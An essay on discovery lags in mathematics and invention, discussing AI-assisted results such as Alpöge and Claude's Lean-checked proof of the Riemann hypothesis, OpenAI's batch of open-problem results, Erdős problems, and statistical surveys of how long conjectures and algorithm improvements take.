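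People announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year. In 2018 even Michael Atiyah, who had won the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, presented one in a lecture, and Science News' *Here’s why we care about attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis* reported that many researchers were sceptical. Experts can need months to find the mistake in a long argument, but it took only about a day to settle whether Alpöge's proof was correct.

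*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes the checks on Alpöge's proof. The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Lean's standard library, and experts had vetted it before he used it. Dozens of people compiled his code without errors. Two programs confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in the library. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

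Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. The rewritten proof also passed Rubinstein's checks.

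The outline is simple enough to describe. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three parts:

1. A certain weighted count of primes stays below a ceiling that grows only slightly faster than √x. The proof shows this for every x between Y and Y^1.5, for values of Y as large as one likes.
2. A zero with real part above 1/2 would be incompatible with that ceiling, so there are none.
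3. The zeros come in mirror pairs, so there are none with real part below 1/2 either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first part. By 22 November, Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers ran to 265 pages and reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it didn't yet prove.

### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge says he had planned since his student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis decades later, and had tried to learn every tool that might be relevant. His timeline for the argument begins on 6 October, about six weeks before the announcement. He had noticed that an argument in OpenAI's recent results resembled a method from 1969, found a simpler problem in which two quite different ideas worked together, and guided Claude towards the corresponding situation for the Riemann hypothesis.

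Sergei Stepanov developed the 1969 method for a version of the Riemann hypothesis that applies to number systems built from polynomials. André Weil had proved this version in the 1940s using much more elaborate theory. In these systems, the hypothesis limits how many solutions an equation can have. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeated ones, so if each solution accounts for M of them, there can be at most d/M solutions.

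Mathematicians find repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but whole numbers don't have derivatives. Alpöge and Claude used *theta lifts* as a substitute. A theta lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another with a different group of symmetries. Claude suggested using a chain of about √X lifts to handle the primes up to X, so the primes up to a million would take about a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected that detail alone to astonish other mathematicians.

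After that, he says, he could no longer follow Claude's work. The later steps rely on parts of number theory in which he is not an expert, and he released the proof before he understood all of it. The mathematician Brian Conrad told *The New York Times* that releasing it then was "frankly completely outrageous". *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a post by a number theorist who blogs under that name, disagrees. It argues that Conrad's view comes from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and that Alpöge shouldn't have had to throw a correct proof away.

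Persiflage first compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing the proof in an infinite library. After a reader objected, he conceded that this made Alpöge sound too passive, and said he didn't know how to judge the achievement. He also couldn't tell how much of Alpöge's record with AI came from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing power, which is hard for anyone outside Anthropic to determine. But Alpöge surely made a real contribution by choosing the simpler problem and the analogy, because they gave Claude a direction to search in.

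### Whether the proof was possible in 1859

The question was open for 167 years, but the discovery lag is much shorter, because most of the proof's ingredients are far more recent than 1859. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Besides Stepanov's idea, *The architecture of the announced proof* lists these tools:

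| Tool | Roughly available from |
|---|---|
| Theta lifts | 1960s and 1970s |
| Bounds in the style of Iwasawa's work on towers of number systems | 1960s, with much stronger versions around 1990 |
| Galois representations (records of the symmetries among an equation's solutions) attached to automorphic forms | about 1970 for the simplest forms, the 2000s and 2010s for many others |

The last row matters most. Alpöge mentions automorphic forms on groups of higher rank, the more complicated kind. If the proof needs the theorems about them from the 2010s, the earliest feasible date is within the last two decades and the discovery lag could be as short as ten years. If it needs only the simpler cases, the lag might be thirty or forty years. Even Stepanov's method alone would limit the lag to 57 years, so 167 years is a large overestimate for this proof.

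A simpler proof could change the earliest feasible date. Alpöge expects large simplifications soon, and a simpler proof of the 9/4 bound on matrix multiplication moved that result's date from 2003 back to 1980. The 76,000-line version is little evidence that such simplifications are coming, because it rewrites the same development more compactly. Still, it seems unlikely that any version of the argument will need only what Riemann knew.

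### How the two delays compare

Both problems stayed open despite researchers' interest in them. Many more people had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis than had worked on minimum spanning trees, but probably few had a serious line of attack at any one time. Most experts worked on partial results because nobody knew how to begin on the whole problem. Alpöge was saving it for later in his career. The people working on minimum spanning trees could make steady progress, and they included some of the best designers of algorithms. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on the problem.

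The AI models also contributed differently to the two results. For spanning trees, GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas with little guidance, and three specialists could then follow and simplify them. This suggests that human experts could have found the proof if they had hit on the right ideas. Much of the 24-year wait was probably avoidable, because the field's tools had changed little since 2002.

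Part of Claude's contribution to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was breadth. The argument combines areas that few people master together, and Alpöge says he hadn't mastered some of them. A well-chosen team of specialists might have had the same knowledge, but they would have needed a reason to work for years on one unproven analogy that Claude could explore in weeks. Breadth is a weaker explanation for the chain of √X lifts, since experts on theta lifts knew the tool and, as far as anyone has reported, hadn't thought of using it that way. So this proof, too, could probably have been found earlier, but by a decade or a few decades rather than 167 years.

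The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also better evidence about what AI can do than the spanning tree result. Dozens of problems about algorithms are as old as the one about spanning trees, and people heard about this one because a model had solved it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. A week before the proof came out, forecasters still expected one around 2035.

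## Open problems given to AI in large numbers, 2025 and 2026

Measuring how often AI solves open problems requires counting its failures, but companies usually announce only its successes. Three trials from 2026 have at least a rough count of the problems attempted.

### OpenAI's 4,000 questions

The largest trial produced OpenAI's results on multiplying whole numbers and matrices. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open questions and on 6 October 2026 published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, roughly one per problem. By 25 November the collection had grown to 730 manuscripts in 375 groups, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？*, 2026).

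The published results "either resolve or make substantial progress on" an open problem, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). A little over 9% of the questions yielded such a result. In the breakdown of the original 372 results by Leech and colleagues, OpenAI lists 63%, or about 234, as fully solved, which is just under 6% of all the questions. For another 27% of those 372, the model solved special cases.

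OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* omits these counts, which are in the online repository that holds the manuscripts, but reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot plan. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that at $100 to $1,000, excluding failed attempts. If each failed question took as long as a successful one, the total was about 32 hours per result, or between $1,000 and $11,000. That is still far less than a mathematician's salary for the months or years such a problem might take.

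About 42% of the top-level results came with a Lean proof. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports the count as 300 of 719 manuscripts, so the percentage of problems may be different. By then, OpenAI had removed three papers because of a sign error and revised more than a dozen others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on that scale normal for research mathematics.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single AI agent. The two exceptions were the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which Leech and colleagues assume took far more than three hours, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

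The model appears to have had a higher success rate on famous problems than on obscure ones. Leech and colleagues count 90 successes among the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. Even if OpenAI posed all 500, the model got a result on 18% of them, compared with about 8% of the remaining questions. If OpenAI posed fewer, the gap is larger. Famous problems tend to have precise statements and a large literature, which may help a model. OpenAI might also have tried harder on them.

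Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples to a conjecture, which a program can sometimes find by searching until it hits one. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement, so the successes also weren't mostly lucky finds.

### How much the choice of problems matters

OpenAI's success rate has varied widely across sets of problems. Leech and colleagues mention an earlier announcement with a rate of 45%. The ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August are at the other extreme, all on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least ten years. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that OpenAI said each solution cost less than $2,000 but did not say how many problems it had tried and failed to solve.

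In *OpenAI, updated*, Persiflage (2026) later passed on a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems, which would be a success rate of 2%. He didn't know how reliable the source was, but the number was in the range he expected. If the rumour is right and failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent up to $100,000 per solution.

The rise from 2% in August to 9% in October does not measure how much the models improved, because the August problems were probably harder on average and the October collection includes partial results.

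Fixing the list of problems in advance avoids some of these difficulties. The research group Epoch AI launched such a list in July 2026, with problems that mathematicians had sorted by significance. Its *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains the method. Epoch AI runs leading models four times on each problem, with a limit of one million tokens (word fragments) per attempt. Everyone can then see which problems a model failed to solve, and a company can't leave those out of its results afterwards.

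### The Erdős problems

The other much-used list is older and consists of problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed throughout his more than 1,500 papers. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Britain, collected them on a website where each problem has a page, a status and a discussion thread. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that the site had 1,105 problems on 31 October 2025, of which 685 were open.

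On this website, "open" means only that, roughly, at least one professional mathematician has searched online for a published solution and found none. Some of the problems are famous, but Erdős mentioned others only once, in passing, and perhaps nobody has ever worked on them seriously.

Google DeepMind gave 700 of the open problems to Aletheia, a research agent that writes a proof, checks it and revises it. Human experts then judged the promising answers. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, reports good answers to 13 problems. Five of the solutions, which Aletheia found on its own, seemed to be new, and the other eight were already in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts only four new ones. By either count, Aletheia found new solutions to less than 1% of the problems.

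| Trial | Problems tried | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Erdős problems | 700 | 4 or 5 new solutions | 0.6–0.7% |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | about 500, by rumour | 10 results | 2% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372 results, about 234 of them full solutions | 9%, or 6% for full solutions |

Many other people were trying AI on problems from the same website. The mathematician Terence Tao started a public wiki to track the results, and Scientific American used it to report that AI had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October 2025. Nobody recorded all the failed attempts, so dividing 100 by 685 would not give a success rate. In many of the 100 cases, the AI only looked up an existing solution. In at least two, a model wrote an original proof with little human help.

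Problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another, was an early milestone. Tao described it as solved "more or less autonomously" by AI, after some feedback on a first attempt. He knew of no earlier solution in print, though people found similar results that used similar methods. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* calls the problem open but minor.

A few months later AI began to solve Erdős problems that many people had worked on. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question that became one of the best known in its field. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs. Suitably scaled square grids give more, but the number of pairs is still n raised to a power that approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better than these grids. The conjecture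 stood for eighty years, until an OpenAI model disproved it on 20 May 2026 by finding arrangements with n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number (noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*).

The August results also included problems 146 and 180, reported in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Both are about how many links a network can have without containing certain patterns. Problem 180 is whether one pattern alone always accounts for how fast this limit grows when several are forbidden at once.

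### Solutions that were already in print

The solutions that AI merely looked up offer a rare chance to measure recognition lag directly, because each has a publication date. In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was using ChatGPT to check the literature when it returned a reference that settled one of the Erdős problems. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then searched systematically and found published solutions to ten problems and useful partial progress on ten more.

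Problem 1089 had one of the longer lags. Google's Gemini found that a remark deep inside a 1981 paper solved it, apparently without its writer realizing, so the answer had been in print for about 45 years. AI solved Problem 397 in January 2026, and people then noticed that it had been the third problem on the first day of China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The website had listed it as open, although examiners had set it almost fourteen years earlier for talented teenagers to solve within a few hours.

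Published solutions to problems still listed as open were common. Scientific American's account implies that more than half of the hundred problems that AI helped to close had solutions in print. If so, at least about 7% of the problems listed as open in October 2025 had already been solved. Google DeepMind's trial found eight published solutions that its human experts hadn't known about, and only five new ones.

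In some cases, the lags overstate how much knowledge was missing. Specialists may have known a solution while the person updating the website did not, and the Chinese examiners knew how to solve their own problem. Even so, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* mentions a "non-trivial amount of futile effort" by mathematicians working on problems that others had already solved.

Ordinary search engines often miss published solutions to Erdős problems because the papers don't mention Erdős and may use different terms throughout. Finding them requires recognising that two statements are equivalent. A good mathematician can do that in minutes when given both, but nobody can read every paper since 1950 to look for a match. Language models have an advantage here because they are trained on a wide range of text. This delay was therefore largely avoidable, and a patient reader could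 have shortened it as much as a brilliant one.

### Neglected or hard

If nearly all the solved problems were ones that nobody had tried, the results would be weak evidence that researchers had overlooked ideas within their reach. Many of the early Erdős results were on such problems. Tao wrote that the solution to Erdős problem 728 was consistent with other cases in which AI had used existing methods, and that most of the earlier solutions later turned up in the literature. Persiflage thought in August that people could use AI to generate a huge number of results good enough for a reasonable journal, though not necessarily for a good or great one.

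A problem's fame isn't a reliable guide to its importance. In 2026 AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old and famous claim about when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* says that experts care mostly about the two-variable version, which remains open.

Theorists had, however, worked hard for years on the problems behind several of OpenAI's October results, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The Mathocalypse*. One concerns the Unique Games Conjecture, from 2002, which says that a certain kind of puzzle is hard to solve even approximately. It implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method can do even slightly better than a standard approximation, unless P equals NP. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

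Moshkovitz found the model's paper horribly written and full of irrelevant citations. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a strange recursive construction. A code here is a way of writing information so that errors show up. She still suspects that a more natural code might work. This suggests that the experts had the motivation and the background but lacked an idea.

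Another result, L = BPL, means that programs with very little memory don't need random choices. Aaronson says that hardly anyone doubted it, but a community of researchers had focused on proving it. One of them, Omer Reingold, joked that he had said nothing when AI came for the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, because he had never worked on it.

In some other cases, the expected answer was wrong. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could quickly carry out any operation on its quantum bits if it could consult a suitable table of ordinary yes-or-no answers. The model proved that it can, though most people had expected the opposite. Researchers who expect something to be impossible mostly look for reasons it can't be done, so the wrong guess may have contributed to the delay.

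In 1970 mathematicians completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. For example, y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5. The same question for fractions stayed open. A formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions could settle it, but nobody could find one of the right type. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's 62-page proof doesn't need such a formula. The proof relies on two other new results from the same collection, so it isn't a simple trick that somebody could have noticed in 1971.

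The judgements differ because they concern different kinds of problems. The early successes on the Erdős list mostly involved problems that few people had tried, but by October the model was also solving problems that whole communities of specialists had failed to solve.

### What has not given way

More than 3,600 of OpenAI's 4,000 questions led to nothing worth publishing. Most of these failures are weak evidence that the question is hard, because the model usually had one prompt and a few hours. A failure on a famous problem is probably better evidence, since many people have strong reasons to keep trying.

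In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven problems. Grigori Perelman solved one in 2003. AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis that November. According to a Yam News report from late November, the problems still open included P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and half of the Yang–Mills existence and mass gap problem.

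Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, reported OpenAI's announcement in October that it had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no choices, can all be met at once. With 100 choices, trying everything means going through about 10^30 combinations. Under the hypothesis, any method needs at least 2^(δn) steps for n choices, where δ is some fixed positive number. Most people expected this to be true, and computer scientists had used it for years to estimate how long hard problems must take. A disproof would not settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. For example, a method that takes 2^(n/log n) steps would be enough to refute the hypothesis, but this number grows faster than any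 fixed power of n, so P may still differ from NP.

The Hodge conjecture concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations. It is the claim that certain features of these shapes, identified using calculus, can all be built from smaller shapes of the same kind. OpenAI's model proved this for one family of unusually symmetrical shapes, called CM abelian varieties. This was the second result obtained outside the company's standard procedure, so the general conjecture has presumably received more than a few hours of work too.

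The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture concerns *elliptic curves*, such as the equation y² = x³ − 2 from above. Its solution (3, 5) leads to others. The line that touches the curve at that point has a slope of 2.7 and meets the curve again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is a second solution in fractions. Repeating such steps gives infinitely many. A curve's *rank* is the number of unrelated starting solutions needed to produce all the others, ignoring any from which these steps give only finitely many solutions. This curve has rank 1. This kind of rank is unrelated to the rank of a matrix format.

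Finding the rank of a curve can be very difficult. It is much easier to take a prime number and count the solutions when only remainders after division by that prime matter. Curves with a high rank tend to have more of these solutions. The conjecture is that the counts for all primes together determine the rank exactly. By November, OpenAI had published partial results on it, but no general proof.

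Researchers also compete to find curves of high rank. In 2006, Noam Elkies of Harvard found one with rank at least 28. He searched a large family of curves, all of fairly high rank, for exceptional members, using counts for many primes to discard unpromising ones. The next record, 29, came in 2024. AI-assisted searches raised it to 32 between August and November 2026, according to *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, a November article in Quanta Magazine.

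Three steps in about three months is much faster than one in eighteen years. But the searches still used Elkies's technique, so the gain came from applying a known idea more thoroughly and perhaps with better programs. Nobody knows yet whether ranks have an upper limit. More searching may raise the record again, but it can't prove that there is no limit.

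## How common long delays are

People remember Karatsuba's and Strassen's methods partly because they came so late, which means we can't use such cases to estimate how often discoveries are late. Suppose 1,000 problems become solvable at the same moment, and each one still open has a 10% chance of being solved in any given year. About half are solved within seven years, but about five are still open after fifty.

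Everything needed to solve those five problems had been available for half a century, and the mathematicians of the period solved the other 995 in the meantime. A historian who studies only the five could easily conclude that those mathematicians were slow. The historian will probably also attribute each delay to something specific, such as an obscure journal or a discouraging conjecture, although in this example the only cause is bad luck. Hindsight makes these mistakes worse, because someone who knows a solution no longer sees the other things people might reasonably have tried.

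AI's results have the same problem in reverse. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao describes them as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". To say how common either kind of case is, we need a sample chosen for an unrelated reason.

### A survey of 166 inventions

In 2026, Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, had Claude estimate the earliest plausible date for each of 166 physical inventions. By these estimates, about 60 of them (36%) came more than 50 years after that date. Claude also estimated when several teams could have managed each invention, and only about 17 (10%) came more than 50 years after that later date. The gaps were shorter after 1900.

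On Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok called it reassuring that most useful technologies appear quite soon after they become possible. He lists the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete as the ideas furthest behind their time, followed by canning and the Jacquard loom, which weaves patterns set by punched cards. The stethoscope perhaps comes closest to a discovery limited by thinking, since René Laennec made the first one in 1816 from a rolled-up sheaf of paper. But he still had to examine patients to learn what the sounds meant.

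These dates are judgements by Claude, a language model. Its training data includes the true dates, which may bias its estimates towards them. Claude can also overlook a part that an invention needed and that wasn't yet available, as Crawford did with the bicycle's bearings, which makes the estimate too early. Potter published the prompt and the full output for every invention, so specialists can check the estimates in their own fields.

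A harder problem is that the survey covers only inventions that exist. No list includes an idea that became possible in 1800 but that nobody has had yet, even though it is already more than two centuries late.

### How long conjectures stay open

Conjectures partly avoid this problem, because mathematicians write them down before anyone proves them. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal 2020) describes data that the research group AI Impacts collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. The group used a method from medical statistics that includes conjectures that are still open. For example, a conjecture posed in 1990 and still open in 2020 counts as having lasted at least 30 years.

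The share of conjectures still open fell with a half-life of 117 years. At that rate, mathematicians settle about 0.6% of open conjectures each year and 26% of any group within 50 years. The Riemann hypothesis has been open for 167 years, which would then be ordinary, since 37% of conjectures would stay open at least that long.

Hisano and Sornette got a somewhat higher rate from a similar list in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012). They found dates for 144 conjectures, of which 60 had been solved by January 2012. They also noticed that the number of conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, roughly as fast as the world's population. Most conjectures are therefore young, which greatly skews the data.

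If the number of open conjectures grows by 2% a year while mathematicians solve 1% of them, it rises by two for each one solved, so there should be about half as many solved conjectures as open ones. Hisano and Sornette had 42 solved and 80 open after dropping waits of less than 20 years, for which the list seemed especially incomplete. These counts fit a solving rate of 1% a year, which means an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69.

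In this model, however, the conjectures already solved waited only 33 years on average, because most of those that need a century haven't been open that long. Anyone who looks only at solved problems will therefore think mathematics is about three times as fast as it is. Individual waits also vary a lot. The table of proved conjectures in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) includes four that were proved between 1962 and 1973, after 60, 78, 8 and 24 years.

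Neither list is a fair sample of mathematical questions. Both come from Wikipedia, and people are more likely to remember a conjecture if it was hard. Hisano and Sornette think many conjectures solved within a few years or decades are missing, so an ordinary question is probably solved much faster than the 1% a year rate suggests. They also stress that they can't draw any firm conclusion, because the number of mathematicians has changed too much and there are too few data.

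They nevertheless put the chance of somebody settling P versus NP by 2024 at 41%. A rate of 1% a year gives that figure for the whole 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the question. But the problem was still open in 2012, and at the same rate, the chance of somebody settling it in the remaining 12 years was only about 11%.

### Improvements to algorithms

In 2010 the US president's science advisers wrote that in many areas better algorithms had sped up computing far more than faster processors had. Their evidence came from a single kind of problem, solving systems of linear equations. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, surveyed a wider range of problems. They listed the problems that 57 textbooks from 11 branches of computing treated as important, then went through more than 1,137 research papers to find when the best growth rate for each had improved.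 This gave them 113 families of algorithms, where a family is all the methods for one problem.

Nearly half the families had improved little or not at all since their first method, while 14% had improved by an average of more than 1,000% a year. The latter were mostly problems where the number of steps once grew exponentially with the input size and now grows as a fixed power of it. A typical family had one or two improvements in its history, and the improvements came in large, irregular jumps. The 1970s were the busiest decade, with improvements in 34% of the families that existed at the time.

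One algorithm family shows how quickly people can find a simple method once they have the question. The task is to find the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum in a list of positive and negative numbers. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a method that takes on the order of n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Within two years, people had found methods that took on the order of n² and then n log n steps. Jay Kadane's method, which Sherry and Thompson date to 1982, takes about n steps. It goes through the list once and keeps track of the best run ending at the current number, which is either that number alone or that number added to the best run ending just before it. The programmer Jon Bentley wrote in a 1984 column that Kadane sketched the method within a minute of hearing the problem.

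A family with no improvements hasn't necessarily had a delay, because the obvious method is sometimes the best one. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of lower bounds by the same research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that around half of the problems already have a method with the best possible growth rate. These problems probably overlap heavily with the half that saw no progress. The obvious method may be the best one even more often for memory than for speed. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory* (2025) reports that nearly 80% of families have had no improvement in the growth of their memory use since the first published algorithm.

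Sherry and Thompson also calculated that between 1940 and 2019, a method taking on the order of n³ steps had on average a 1.55% chance per year of being replaced by one taking on the order of n². The yearly chance of going from n² to n was 0.5%. These rates are close to those for conjectures, but they include problems where no better method exists, so the rates for the other problems must be higher.

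Sherry and Thompson count time only from 1940, so that very old algorithms don't get an average improvement of almost zero. This is sensible for comparing algorithms with computer hardware, but it understates long delays. Karatsuba's multiplication method would count as 20 years late instead of 323. The survey also couldn't include improvements that nobody had found yet. It covered matrix multiplication, for example, but the 9/4 bound came five years later.

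### Ideas that several people found at once

Two people often find the same good idea within a year or two of each other, which would seldom happen if good ideas usually went unnoticed for decades. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, logarithms, the telegraph and natural selection.

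Robert Merton thought the true number of multiple discoveries was in the thousands. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) describes the theory that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention.

Even a very long list of independent discoveries of the same thing would understate how often they could happen, because people rarely rediscover what they can read about. Merton therefore argued in 1961 that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives the example of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left much of his work unpublished. Other people made many of the same discoveries without knowing about his, sometimes decades later. Cavendish found the rule now called Ohm's law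 in 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827.

In mathematics, Takakazu Seki's work on the Bernoulli numbers, which appear in formulas for sums such as 1⁴ + 2⁴ + … + n⁴, was published in Japan in 1712, and Jacob Bernoulli's was published in Switzerland in 1713. Both men were already dead, and there is no sign that either knew of the other.

But two people finding something in the same year shows only that the discovery had become likely by then. It might have been possible long before. Several people worked out versions of the fast Fourier transform in the early 1960s, when computers had given them a reason to, and the method was still more than a century and a half old. Whitty (2018), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, is accordingly wary of saying that "the time was ripe" and leaving it there. Some of his examples come with the date of an earlier result that opened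 the way:

| Result | Independent proofs | Earlier result | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem (how common primes are) | two in 1896 | 1859 | 37 years |
| Van der Waerden's conjecture of 1926, about tables whose rows and columns each add up to 1 | two around 1980 | 1936–37 | about 43 years |
| A rule about the sizes of Moufang loops, a kind of algebraic system | three around 2003 | 1987 | about 16 years |
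| Small gaps between primes | two in 2013 | 2005 | 8 years |

These intervals are upper limits on the discovery lag, because a proof may also have needed later results. Both proofs of the prime number theorem, for example, used Jacques Hadamard's results from 1893. Still, the van der Waerden case shows that two proofs can appear at almost the same time even when the inequality they both rely on has been in print for more than forty years. Whitty notes that a weaker result about twenty years earlier had pointed the way.

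Ogburn and Thomas's list also contains some long gaps between discoveries of the same idea. Henry Briggs had a shortcut for calculating logarithms in 1624, and the next person they list for it is Robert Flower in 1771. Blaise Pascal's theorem about hexagons dates from 1639, and Colin Maclaurin's version from about 1720. Such pairs are evidence that people can find the same idea more than once, but hardly evidence that they find it without long delays.

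Merton himself acknowledged that historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others were working on the same problem and failed. Without that number, nobody can say how many people, and of what ability, are needed to make a discovery likely within a given time.

### Whether short proofs are easy to find

Some long-open questions have very short answers, which makes the wait look especially avoidable. One such answer appeared in 2002 and another in 2019.

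In August 2002 Manindra Agrawal and his students Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena, at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur, found a way to test whether any number is prime in *polynomial time*. This means the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the number of digits. Trying every possible factor is infeasible for long numbers, since a 100-digit number can need up to 10^50 divisions. Fast tests existed by the late 1970s, but they either used random choices or relied on an unproved generalisation of the Riemann hypothesis.

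The new test starts from the old fact that a number n is prime exactly when it divides every coefficient of (x + 1)^n except the first and the last. For 5, the coefficients are 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, and 5 divides the middle four. For 4, they are 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, and 4 doesn't divide 6. Checking all the coefficients would take even longer than trial division. Agrawal and his students instead added coefficients that are r places apart, which leaves only r sums to check, and repeated this with x + 2, x + 3 and so on. They proved that, for a suitable small r, a modest number of these checks is enough to tell whether n is prime, after ruling out small factors and exact powers such as 3⁵.

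The preprint was nine pages long. The fact about coefficients is centuries old, but the question of whether primality can be tested in polynomial time goes back only to the 1960s, so the delay was under forty years. The first version used a theorem from 1985, but Hendrik Lenstra soon simplified the argument and removed the need for that theorem. Agrawal and Somenath Biswas had already used the fact about coefficients in a randomized test in 1999, and removing the randomness took three more years.

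The other proof settled the *sensitivity conjecture*, which Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy had posed in 1992. It concerns rules that turn yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no answer. A rule's sensitivity is the largest number of inputs that would each change the answer if flipped alone. The conjecture was that several other measures of a rule's complexity can't exceed a fixed power of its sensitivity.

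Craig Gotsman and Nati Linial had shown that it was enough to prove a statement about cubes. On an ordinary cube, you can choose four of the eight corners so that no two are joined by an edge, but any five corners include one with at least two neighbours among the five. In 2019 Hao Huang proved that in n dimensions, any set of more than half the corners includes one with at least √n neighbours in the set.

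His proof is short, and almost all of it can be given without technical terms. We put a plus or minus sign on each edge so that every square face has an odd number of minus signs. We then colour the corners alternately black and white, and write any numbers on the black ones. On each white corner, we write the sum of its neighbours' numbers, each multiplied by the sign on the connecting edge, divided by √n. The same rule then holds at the black corners, because the contributions from the two routes between opposite corners of a square cancel.

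Any set of more than half the corners leaves out fewer corners than there are black ones, so there are more free numbers than corners that must be zero. We can therefore choose numbers that are zero everywhere outside the set but not all zero. At the corner with the largest number, ignoring signs, the signed sum of the neighbours is √n times as large as that number. No neighbour has a larger number, so at least √n neighbours must have nonzero numbers. Those neighbours all belong to the set, because every corner outside it has the number zero.

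Huang's page-long proof uses only mathematics from the nineteenth century or earlier, though the question is newer. Specialists had known the question for 27 years, and Huang had thought about it on and off for about seven. It's hard to believe that they all missed something easy. A page of 3,000 characters, drawn from 50 symbols, can be filled in about 10^5,097 ways, and the difficulty is in finding the right one. Huang's proof depends on putting signs on the edges, an idea that nothing in the question suggests.

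A short proof is easy to check even when it took a long time to find. The Jacobian conjecture had been open since 1939 when an AI's counterexample appeared in July 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that others had verified it by the next morning.

Short proofs make a delay easier to date because they have few ingredients. But they are unusual, and people retell them for that reason. One of the four conjectures from Kang and colleagues' table was posed in 1902, and Walter Feit and John Thompson's proof of it fills 255 pages.

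### Mathematics and physical invention

Putting the surveys side by side suggests at first that mathematics is much slower:

| Sample | Clock starts | Done within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Potter's inventions | earliest plausible date | 64% |
| Potter's inventions | several teams could have managed it | 90% |
| All conjectures, Bergal's rate | somebody poses the conjecture | 26% |
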